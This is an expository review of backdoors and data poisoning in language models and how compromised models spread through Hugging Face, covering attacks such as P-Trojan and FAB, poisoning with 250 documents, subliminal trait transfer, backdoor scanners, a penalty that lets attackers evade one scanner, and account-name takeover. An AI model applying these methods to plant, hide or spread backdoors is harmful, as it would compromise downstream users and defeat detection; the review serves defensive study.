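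Hubinger and colleagues tested safety training, but most users fine-tune a model for a task. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this more common case in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They planted backdoors that made small models reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when a request to classify a text's sentiment contained the trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, and later on programming and mathematics mixed with some of the clean sentiment examples.

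Their own attack, P-Trojan, searches for trigger words that make the two gradients point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). In one comparison, the similarity was 0.20 for an ordinary trigger made of rare words and 0.60 for P-Trojan's trigger. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Backdoor | At release | After clean training on the same task | After training on code and mathematics |
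| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare words as trigger | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Trigger optimized only for initial success | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Direct edit of the weights | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Rare words as trigger | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Trigger optimized only for initial success | 100 | 77 | 29 |
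| Llama-3.2-1B | Direct edit of the weights | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Simple backdoors mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) also found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken backdoors that make a model reproduce up to 10,000 characters of the attacker's text. P-Trojan survived because Cui and colleagues had designed it to withstand fine-tuning.

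P-Trojan's 100% success rate depends partly on the sentiment examples in the last stage of training. Without them, the rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%. Mixing in old examples is a common way to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills, and here it also helped preserve the backdoor. The attack may also have made the model worse at mathematics. After all the training, the P-Trojan version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 41% on mathematics, compared with 59% for a clean model, so an agent comparing scores might have rejected it. When Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the training stages, the model scored 58% on mathematics and the backdoor still worked 98% of the time.

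Whether a backdoor survives can also depend on the fine-tuning settings. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes backdoors in models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. After 25 passes over clean data, the backdoors still succeeded at least 99% of the time if the learning rate was 0.00003 or lower. At 0.0001, the success rate fell to between 0% and 69%, depending on a setting that keeps the weights small. Accuracy on the task stayed at 99% or 100%. An agent that tunes the learning rate for the best score could therefore remove a backdoor or keep it without seeing any difference in accuracy.

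*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input and makes the model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy would have given the user no reason to suspect a backdoor.

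Backdoors planted during pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge collection of text, can also survive fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. The attack rarely succeeded at first, because the base model had not yet learned the chat template that the attack relied on. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught it the template, and the backdoor appeared. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of 32 attempts. In a model with 4 billion parameters (weights), the success rate with an ordinary string as the trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after two further stages of clean training. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate reached only 13.1% and ended at 10.5%. If all prompts were equally susceptible and the attempts independent, 92% would mean about 8% per attempt.

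Results for one model often don't hold for another. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran published attacks under the same conditions. Weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models lost much of their effect on newer ones. Another attack uses a backdoor that is learned in one language and carries over to others. Its reported results on larger models were nearly perfect, but it failed completely on the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters.

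### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Deliberately removing a backdoor works better than relying on ordinary fine-tuning to remove it. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B models that use tools. One model transferred money when it saw an address from a certain part of a network. The defender doesn't know this trigger, so they train a second backdoor into the model with a trigger of their own. They then train the model to behave correctly when it sees that second trigger, in the hope of removing both backdoors.

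In 115 experiments, adding the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. Sometimes the original trigger set off the defender's chosen action instead of the attacker's. After the defender trained out its own backdoor, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Attackers can make this defense harder by planting several backdoors together, which cut the share erased by adding the defender's backdoor to about 36%. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model even after it had stopped misbehaving.

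*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training as another method that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. It concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably clean a model, but that specialised removal can reduce the risk. This seems a fair reading of the later work. *Sleeper Agents* was right that a backdoor can survive a great deal of training, but many simple backdoors don't, and a defender who tries to remove one has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

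An ML agent has no reason to try to remove poisoning unless its instructions include that task. Removal takes extra training time and doesn't improve the benchmark score. In one version of Huang and colleagues' method, it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that behave normally until someone fine-tunes them. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's data or do anything after publishing the model. Their method, FAB, lowers three losses together:

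L = λ₁ ℓ_normal(θ) + λ₂ ℓ_attack(ft(θ)) + λ₃ ℓ_attack(θ + ε)

The λ values set how much each term counts. The ℓ_normal term keeps the published model close to a well-behaved one. In the middle term, ft(θ) is the model after 50 steps of simulated fine-tuning on general instructions, so the attacker is looking for weights that are harmless when published but produce bad behavior after fine-tuning. The last term adds random noise ε to the weights to help the attack survive kinds of fine-tuning that the attacker didn't simulate.

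Gloaguen and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 2,000 steps on ordinary public datasets. In one test, the planted behaviour was to mention "McDonald" in answers as a hidden advertisement. In another, the model was supposed to lose its safeguards and answer harmful requests. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred, in percent, before fine-tuning and after training on four kinds of data.

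| Model | Behaviour | Before | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B with FAB | Advertisement | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Phi-2 with FAB | Advertisement | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with FAB | Harmful answers | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untouched | Harmful answers | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

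The untouched model also became less safe, because fine-tuning often weakens a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless. FAB made the drop in safety much larger. Fine-tuning on general instructions didn't activate the advertisement, probably because it taught the model to answer the same kind of prompt normally.

The attack is less robust than Gloaguen and colleagues suggest. In repeated runs of the advertisement test on medical questions, its success rate was 43.6% after full fine-tuning at their usual learning rate, but 0.6% at double that rate and 4.8% at a fifth of it. Training a LoRA adapter instead gave 8.8%. An agent might well use settings near the usual ones, which are common defaults, but an agent that trained an adapter to save memory would mostly have escaped the attack. The attacked Llama-3.2-1B also scored about seven points lower than the clean version on ARC, a test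 of school science, so an agent that chose by benchmark score would have been less likely to pick it.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters, because the attack takes a lot of computation. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, with an attack that was not designed for fine-tuning. After 100 steps of training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the planted content appeared 71% of the time, and a planted backdoor worked 93% of the time. With CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, the planted content never appeared, and the backdoor's success rate peaked at 14% before dropping to zero. It is not yet clear which kinds of data activate the attack.

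A safety test of the downloaded checkpoint would have missed these attacks, but a test of the fine-tuned model could catch them. The advertisement and the harmful answers need no trigger, and Gloaguen and colleagues saw them after a few hundred training steps. They also suggest quantizing the checkpoint or adding noise to it before training, as a way to bring out the hidden behaviour with little compute. The test has to cover more than the agent's own goal, because someone who measured only accuracy on medical questions might never see the model answer a harmful request. Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version in which fine-tuning activates a backdoor triggered by a keyword, which even a broad test could miss.

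### How few poisoned examples are enough

An attacker can also poison the data instead of the weights. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which random text followed a trigger word, to make the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

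The study found that the same number of poisoned documents works on models of different sizes. An attacker therefore does not need to control a certain share of the training data, and a larger dataset is not protection in itself. Poisoned documents are also harder to find in a larger dataset. Banerjee and Aarne cite the result as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, but it does not show that. A separate study of 24 models, which they also cite, supports their claim more directly, since larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly.

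The main experiments tested pretraining, which an ML agent rarely does. Producing gibberish is also harmless and probably easier to teach than, say, writing subtly insecure code. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller fine-tuning tests, but the figure of 250 may not hold for other behaviours or datasets.

Even so, the figure of 250 helps estimate how likely an agent is to see poisoned data when it reads a sample. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 examples, about as many as Claude Opus 4.5 first managed to train on in the PostTrainBench run, and 250 of them (1.25%) are poisoned. An agent that reads five random rows has about a 6% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and an agent that reads 20 has about a 22% chance.

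A reviewer can read a poisoned row without recognising it as poisoned. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the poisoned examples contained no harmful text, and each answer was just a word of agreement such as "Sure". After a model was fine-tuned on such examples, a trigger could make it go on to produce harmful content. A filter that looks for harmful answers would have found none in the dataset.

Poisoned public data has already affected at least one well-known model. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could later exploit that text to get past the model's safeguards.

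### Traits passed on through generated data

Agents may have another model write their training data instead of downloading it, and that model may come from a hub. If the model has a backdoor, it could write poisoned examples. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) cites an attack called VIA, in which poison spreads through generated data even when the requests for that data are clean. An agent that read every generated example might notice something wrong.

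*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which reading the training data would not reveal the trait it passes on. The researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. A tendency to give harmful answers also passed from teacher to student in this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

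The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a base model. When they came from different ones, it mostly disappeared. A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Let the student have the base weights θ₀, and let the teacher have θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The part of this movement that lies in the direction of Δ is proportional to

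Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. This is true for any prompt, including one that asks for a list of numbers. If the student came from another base model, the same Δ would not represent the same trait, so the argument would fail. The argument is also exact only for small changes and a single step, but the experiments suggest the effect survives longer training.

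An agent can easily end up fine-tuning a model on examples written by another model with the same base. If its task is to improve Qwen3-8B on medical questions, a popular medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B is an obvious choice for writing the examples, since it has been trained on the subject and uses the same chat template. Any hidden preference in that fine-tune could then pass to the agent's model through correct and harmless medical answers. Using a model from a different family to write the examples would mostly prevent this, although ordinary poisoned examples could still get through.

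The traits transferred in the 2025 experiments were always active. The experiments did not test whether a backdoor with a secret trigger would transfer as easily. A single step towards the teacher's weights could transfer part of the backdoor, but the prompts used to generate the data would probably not contain the trigger, so the teacher's outputs might contain little information about it.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

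Suppose that a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. The probability that a test with 1,000 prompts includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, a tester would need about three million prompts. In use, a model that receives a million prompts a day would meet the trigger on most days, and an attacker who has access to the model can simply type it.

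The calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often wrong. Microsoft found that part of a trigger can be enough, and that in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off planted behaviour. If 50 variants each occurred once in a million prompts, the same test would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them.

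Attackers can also choose a common trigger. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* lists earlier attacks triggered by everyday words, or by the length or language a user requests for the answer. A trigger that appears in one prompt in a thousand would turn up in 63% of tests that use a thousand prompts. But the tester would still have to notice the result, which is easy if the model produces gibberish and hard if it recommends a slightly worse medicine. Benchmarks also cover a narrow range of prompts. If the trigger is a request in French, an English benchmark of any size will never contain it.

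### Finding backdoors in open weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor without waiting for the trigger to appear. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model with markers from its chat template and searches the output for short pieces of text that might be triggers.

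The scanner then tests how the model reacts to each candidate. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token, away from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output much more predictable, because the model gives the planted response instead of one of many reasonable answers. The scanner needs no training or knowledge of the planted behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and describes the false-alarm rate as low. Khilar reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

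This is probably the best result so far for a practical scanner, but the scanner works best on fixed triggers with fixed responses. Microsoft says that triggers leading to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption, that a model will reveal its own trigger, on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

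Khilar's method checks a suspect model without running it. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary. All fine-tunes of the same base model tend to affect similar tokens, so Khilar compares each token's value with its average in a few clean fine-tunes and looks for the token that stands out most. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

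The method's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate test of the method as a detector, it flagged none of six clean models. That result is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%. The method also needs the correct base model, and many uploaders don't name one. Khilar's main results come from an artificial task and two models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

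An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added a penalty to the poisoning loss that discouraged the pattern the method looks for. The method then found none of the triggers in eight models, although the backdoors worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. An attacker can read a published scanner's code and test poisoned models against it before uploading anything.

Other recent tests had less favourable results. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models in a small test but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that needs no access to the weights and repeatedly feeds a model's answer back to it as the next prompt. The method found triggers in 2.16% of rounds on backdoored models and raised false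 alarms in 0.17% of rounds on clean ones. If we assume for simplicity that all models are alike and the rounds are independent, 200 rounds would find a trigger in 99% of backdoored models and raise a false alarm in 29% of clean ones.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a platform scanning every new model than for an agent scanning one checkpoint. Hugging Face receives nearly 4,000 new models a day, so even a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 40 false alarms daily, probably far more than the number of real backdoors. An agent that gets a false alarm can easily pick another checkpoint.

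A detector can also check each prompt while the finished model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B with a simple trigger. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. When triggered prompts are rare, though, even a very good detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Cui and colleagues tested a different detector, BadActs, on P-Trojan. It caught 99% of triggered prompts but also flagged 10% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a million were triggered, BadActs would raise about 100,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt it caught.

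There may also be backdoors that no scanner can find. Khilar cites proofs that, for some kinds of neural network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test of them. These proofs don't cover backdoors planted by training on poisoned data, and there is an argument that a behaviour simple enough for a model to learn this way is also simple enough for someone with the weights to reconstruct.

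## How a compromised artifact spreads through derived models

A fault in one repository can reach people who have never heard of that repository. One person fine-tunes the faulty model, another quantizes the result, and a third builds an application on the quantized copy. This matters because derived models are popular, making up about 37% of text-generation downloads in a table that Suri and colleagues compiled in 2025. Whether the application still has the fault depends on the kind of fault and what each person copied.

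### What each kind of copy keeps

| Route | Harmful code | Backdoor or bias in the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model | Usually gone from the weight files, but custom code and chat template can stay | Sometimes survives |
| Quantized copy | As for a fine-tuned model | Probably survives |
| Merge | As for a fine-tuned model | Weaker, may survive |
| Adapter | Stays in the original repository, which the user also has to download | Stays in the original weights |
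| Generated training data | Gone | Can reappear in the new model's behaviour |
| Software package | Stays if the package contains the files | Stays if the package contains the files |
| Hosted application | Can run on the host's server | Reaches the application's users |
| Mirror on another site | Stays | Stays |

The entries for quantized copies and merges rest on how these methods work, not on experiments.

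A harmful pickle file runs the attacker's code when somebody opens it. The program then holds ordinary arrays of numbers in memory, and when the user saves the fine-tuned model, the library writes a new file from those arrays. The new file normally doesn't contain the attacker's code, even if it is also a pickle. But an attacker who has stolen the user's hub password can add new code to the published model.

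Custom Python files are more likely to carry over because the derived model needs them to run. The `transformers` library can copy them into the new repository or record in `config.json` that they are in the original one. In the second case, the original owner can change the derived model's code by uploading a new version. Chat templates usually carry over too. Fogel and colleagues found few distinct ones in GGUF files, which suggests that people who convert models rarely edit the templates.

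Quantizing rounds each weight *w* to s × round(*w*/s), where s is the distance between neighbouring values. If a block of weights ranges from −0.08 to 0.08 and each is stored in 4 bits, the 16 available values are about 0.011 apart, and no weight moves by more than about 0.005. The rounding doesn't depend on what a weight is for, so a quantized copy that still answers medical questions well has probably also kept a backdoor that the model had learned equally well.

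A merge dilutes a backdoor. Suppose two models come from the same base weights θ₀, with a harmless change Δ₁ in one and a backdoor's change Δ₂ in the other. Their average is

θ₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

Half of Δ₂ may be too little for the trigger to work, but an attacker who expects people to merge the model could make Δ₂ larger.

An adapter leaves the original weights, and any backdoor in them, unchanged, though it may suppress the backdoor's behaviour. The adapter itself can also be compromised. Anyone can add its update *BA* to the original weights *W* and publish the sum as an ordinary model, which has no separate adapter file to inspect.

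Generated training data transfers only behaviour, not files or weights, as with the preference for owls in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. Memorised test questions can carry over by most of the same routes as a backdoor, and may also raise the derived model's benchmark score.

### The shape of model families

Laufer and colleagues built family trees from 1.86 million Hugging Face models. Most large families are wide and shallow, with many models derived directly from one base model, but a few lines of descent reach nearly 40 generations. Quantized copies and adapters seldom have descendants, and merges are rare.

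Their counts of fine-tunes show that the trees are shallow. Excluding merges, they found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. In 40,922 cases (21%), the parent was itself a fine-tune, and in 10,965 (6%), so was the grandparent. A backdoor would therefore usually have to survive only one round of fine-tuning to reach most of a family. If each round removed half of the remaining backdoors (a hypothetical rate), about 3% would be left after five rounds.

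In the same data, the 191,072 fine-tunes form 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning models with the same parent. Each fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings on average, mainly because a few families are enormous. The model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs.

A fault in one of these popular base models could spread to thousands of others, but attackers would have trouble planting one, because most such models come from well-known companies. They could more easily publish a fine-tune or a quantized copy, which will usually have few descendants. The concentration of derived models on a few bases also helps defenders, since careful checks of a few dozen base models would cover a large share of all derived ones. However, it makes hidden traits more likely to pass from teacher to student models through generated data, because the two will more often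 share a base model.

### 16,977 flagged models

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced flagged models from the hub into other people's work. They took 16,977 models from the January 2026 version of Protect AI's security database, which had covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. The database lists models for three reasons: code that could run when someone opens the file, unsafe operations that could run while the model is in use, and backdoors built into a model's structure. The study did not cover data poisoning.

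They searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for the exact name of each model. They identified derived models by the tags uploaders use to declare a parent model. They also looked for software packages from the repositories that mentioned a flagged model, and for Hugging Face Spaces whose code mentioned one.

| Where they looked | Flagged models with a match | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
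| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 code repositories |
| Packages on GitHub | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 code repositories |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models with 22,963 downloads |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

These numbers measure how widely the models are used, but not how many people an attack has reached. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a program can name a model without ever loading it. A flagged model may also be harmless. The one with the most mentions (976) is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software, and the one with the most fine-tuned descendants (100) is YOLO11, from the company Ultralytics. Nguyen and colleagues at one point call flagged models "confirmed malicious artifacts", but their data do not support this for the whole list.

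The counts are probably too low in other respects. The search missed programs that build a model's name while running, and it could not find derived models whose uploaders hadn't declared a parent.

Four flagged models account for 206 of the 419 fine-tunes. One of them, `medalpaca-7b`, is a medical language model with 32 fine-tuned descendants. An agent with the medical-questions goal might well consider this model. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone has tampered with it.

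Of the 419 fine-tunes, 43 (10%) were also flagged, compared with about 1% of all the repositories Protect AI had scanned. Nguyen and colleagues take such cases as a sign that vulnerabilities can pass from parent to child. However, fine-tuning normally produces new weight files, so a flagged child may share only its parent's pickle format and not the instructions in the parent's file. Finding out would require comparing the instructions in the two files.

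### The DistilBERT example

Nguyen and colleagues follow one model through all four places. It is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that the user lxyuan trained to classify text in several languages as positive or negative. It has over 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when opened.

The model's name appears 594 times in 449 code repositories, including those of Spark NLP (a well-known library for analysing text) and Activepieces (a program for automating office tasks). Five of the repositories also publish container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The name also appears in 82 Spaces, some of which load the model directly on Hugging Face's servers.

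Users had fine-tuned the model into 24 other models, which had 11,925 downloads in total. Only four of these had switched to safetensors. Most of the other 20, which kept the older format, had no scan result, and several of those with a result had triggered warnings about their pickle files.

The example shows how widely a model can spread after a warning, but some of the 594 mentions pose little risk. The relevant Activepieces file is written in TypeScript, a language for web programs, so it probably sends text to a hosted copy of the model instead of opening the pickle file. The container images may also contain only the model's name. If the original file were malicious, the 24 derived models would most likely not contain its code, but the people who made them might have run that code on their own machines.

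### What developers check before loading

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs use flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 code repositories, replaced each flagged model's name with the same placeholder, and turned the files into graphs of how data moves through a program. An algorithm then searched for the most frequent patterns around the placeholder. It found 809 patterns, and removing those contained in larger ones left 195.

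Most programs pass the model's name directly to a loading function or store it in a variable first. Others pass it to a function of their own, or load the model only under some condition, such as when there is no saved copy. None of the frequent patterns found in these programs included a check of the publisher or the file's hash. The search could have missed checks that only a few developers wrote, but such checks are evidently not common.

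A closer analysis of 289 of the models found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the model's weakness. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safety setting for pickle files, and in 261 the developer had left the setting out or turned it off. The other 20 involved Keras and TensorFlow. Some of the 261 may be safe in practice, because recent versions of PyTorch restrict loading by default. In 48 places, though, the developer had explicitly set `trust_remote_code=True`.

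### Missing lineage records

Finding every model affected by a compromised parent requires a record of which models were derived from it. According to *modelDNA* (2026), this record on Hugging Face is mainly the optional `base_model` field in the model card, which the hub does not verify.

Researchers can fill some of the gaps from other files. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that some models name their parent only in the card's metadata, and others only in `config.json`, where the training software may have written it automatically. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) also had to combine several sources to build its family network.

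The text of a model card can also help identify a model's parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined a test in which a program ranks possible parents for 2,055 derived models. The test's makers had removed the metadata from the cards but left the text. The score was the mean of 1/rank of the true parent, so a perfect score was 1. A method that used only the network of known links between models scored 0.549. Ranking the models named in the card's text first raised this to 0.831. But every model in the test had a known parent, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works when uploaders wrote nothing, and the method offers no protection against an uploader who lies.

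A model's parent is harder to hide when its weights can be compared with those of other models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derived model still resembles its parent. When the makers of Reflection-70B presented it as a breakthrough fine-tune in September 2024, other users compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims did not hold up. *modelDNA* compares samples of two models' weights and gives a probability that one descends from the other. Its developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed link, so it will presumably leave doubtful cases undecided. Comparing weights also can't be expected to identify a model that only generated the training data.

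Derived models tend to have less documentation than their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that around 30% of derived models have cards labeled as automatically generated. A warning on the parent's card may therefore be missing from the child's.

### Why removal does not recall copies

When Hugging Face removes a repository, new downloads from it fail. Existing copies stay on users' computers, in container images and on other sites. Derived models stay on the hub under their own names. If Hugging Face removed lxyuan's model, all 24 of its fine-tunes would still be available.

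Many ordinary software projects keep a list of the exact packages they use, and tools such as npm audit and GitHub's Dependabot compare the list with published warnings and alert the developer. Nguyen and colleagues find no mature equivalent for models. One would also be harder to build, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the file's hash. A warning that listed the parent model's hash would match exact copies but not fine-tuned or quantized versions.

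Removing a compromised model does not affect programs that already contain a copy of it, so they keep running with the fault. Programs that refer to the model only by name stop working, which is inconvenient but safe as long as nobody else can take over the name.

### Deleted account names

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a model under the old address.

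The takeover is harder to notice if the owner had first moved the model to another account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs that use the old address keep working and their developers have no reason to change it. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model replaces the redirect. If the owner had deleted the model without moving it, users would get an error until someone registered the name.

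Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry are cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each, Saraf and Balassiano found listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model with code that connected back to their own server. When they deployed the model through the cloud service, they gained access to the machine running it. They then removed the code. They told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment.

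They also found several models with reusable names on Kaggle, which Google also owns, and found thousands of code repositories that refer to such names. They wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed, but Hugging Face may have changed its rules since.

Agents may be especially exposed to this attack because they often load datasets whose names they remember from training, and the owner may have deleted the account since then. Checking the owner's name would have protected an agent from the false Privacy Filter repository, but here the agent would find the name it expected. Saraf and Balassiano tested only models, but the same attack would presumably work on datasets, because a dataset's address also starts with an account name.

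### When agents publish for other agents

When an agent publishes a model, other agents can choose it as their starting point. Suppose an agent fine-tunes a backdoored medical checkpoint and publishes the result, and a second agent trains that model further and publishes its own version. The second agent's model card may name only the first agent's model, so a person reading it would see no mention of the backdoored checkpoint.

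Hugging Face's command-line tool, `hf`, may push agents towards the same popular models. *Designing the hf CLI* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that agents learn commands much faster from examples than from descriptions, and one example in the tool's help text lists models sorted by downloads. The sample output for agents lists each model's name, date, downloads, likes, task and tags, but no security scan result. If an agent downloads a model from the top of the list, it may add to the download count that put the model there.

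Agents already use Hugging Face heavily. Between April and early June 2026, the company counted 48.6 million requests from 39,500 Claude Code users and 36.4 million from 34,800 Codex users. In June, these two programs made 44% of the requests that Hugging Face could attribute to agents, so an attacker who found a description that appealed to both would reach a large share of agent traffic. Delangue (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on X in April that most of the company's usage now came from agents, but gave no figures.

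None of these numbers separates uploads from searches and downloads, so it is unclear how many of the nearly 4,000 new models a day come from agents. Figures for program code suggest that the share could grow quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found signs of AI help in 6% of the servers published in January 2025 to give agents access to tools, and in 62% of those published in February 2026. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026. But writing a program with an agent's help is much more common than training a model, so neither figure is a good estimate of agents' share of new models on the hub.

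Whether a fault can keep spreading in this way depends on *r*, the average number of new published models that each affected model passes it on to. If *r* stays below 1, one compromised model leads on average to

r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

further ones, and the spread dies out. If *r* is above 1, the number of affected models grows with each generation. In Laufer and colleagues' data, each fine-tune had on average 40,922 / 191,072, or 0.21, declared fine-tunes of its own. Even if every one of them kept the fault, a typical compromised fine-tune would lead to only about 0.27 more.

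This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out undeclared descendants and many of the models were still new. It is also an average, and agents that choose by score or downloads will concentrate on a few models. If ten agents built on the same leading fine-tune and half of their models kept its fault, *r* for that fine-tune would be 5. Hugging Face could measure how often agents build on the same model, because it already labels many requests with the name of the agent that made them.

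## How much time is left for human review

How far a fault spreads also depends on the detection time and the review window. Detection time is the time from an artifact's upload until it is removed or a public warning is issued about it. The review window is the time from when an agent chooses the artifact until the result is used or published, during which a person can still step in.

Suppose a warning appears *D* days after the upload, the agent picks the artifact when it is *a* days old, and the review window lasts *w* days. Someone who looks for warnings just before publishing will see this one only if

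a + w ≥ D

If a developer picks a poisoned dataset on the day it is uploaded and works on her model for two weeks, a warning issued after seven days reaches her before she publishes. An agent that finishes in ten hours publishes six and a half days before that warning. If defenders cut detection time to three days, the agent would still publish more than two days before the warning. The risk therefore grows when agents shorten the time for review faster than defenders shorten detection time.

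The time left for review depends on the kind of fault. Harmful code runs when someone loads the file, often minutes after choosing it, so a human developer has hardly more time to step in than an agent does. Poisoned data and altered weights usually do no harm until someone uses or publishes the new model, so a developer who works more slowly than an agent has more time to find them.

### How long malicious repositories stayed up

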